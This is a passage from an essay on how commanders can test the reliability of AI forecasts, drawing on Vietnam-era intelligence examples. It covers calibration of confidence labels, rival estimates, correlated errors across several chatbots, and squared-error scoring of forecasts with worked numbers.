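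The stated uncertainty may also be wrong. Many hamlet advisers saw little value in the confidence levels on their own forms. When a model labels a claim "high confidence", that label is itself a claim, and somebody has to check how often claims with that label turn out to be true.

A rival estimate would make it easier for commanders to question an AI system's figures. The CIA's lower estimate of destroyed trucks gave Washington a reason to doubt the Air Force's count, but the agency gave up its higher estimates of enemy strength in negotiations with MACV. A rival estimate would mainly require a second staff with its own access to the reports and the right to disagree in writing.

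It is tempting to use a second chatbot instead. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* promotes the three models on GenAI.mil as a way to get a "first, second and third opinion". Suppose each is right 80 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent and all three agree, the chance that they are right is:

0.8³ ÷ (0.8³ + 0.2³) ≈ 98 percent

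If the models always make the same errors, their agreement adds nothing and the chance is still 80 percent. Three models that read the same false report from a district chief will be closer to this case. Comparing their answers would be more useful for catching one model's misreading than for catching a lie in the report.

Scoring forecasts after the event tests whether the system, or a person, can be trusted to make the next forecast. It provides the kind of feedback that NORAD's duty officers had and the lieutenants tracking trucks in Laos lacked. A common method squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better.

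Suppose an AI system gives each of 50 garrisons an 80 percent chance of holding out for a month, and 30 of them do. The squared error of its forecast is 0.04 for each garrison that holds and 0.64 for each that falls, an average of 0.28. With this short calculation, a general could learn that the system's confident forecasts were less accurate than a forecast of 50 percent for every garrison, which would have averaged 0.25.

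A commander should not conclude too much from one month of forecasts, because garrisons may surrender when their neighbours do, so forecasts about 50 garrisons are not 50 separate tests. His own decisions also affect the results. If he reinforces a garrison because the system predicts its fall, and it holds, the forecast will look wrong even if the garrison would have fallen without help. Forecasts are of little help with questions that nobody will be able to answer later, and they must have an independent judge. If the system predicts that government control will increase, and the only check is its own summary the next month, the score will measure only whether the system's outputs are consistent.
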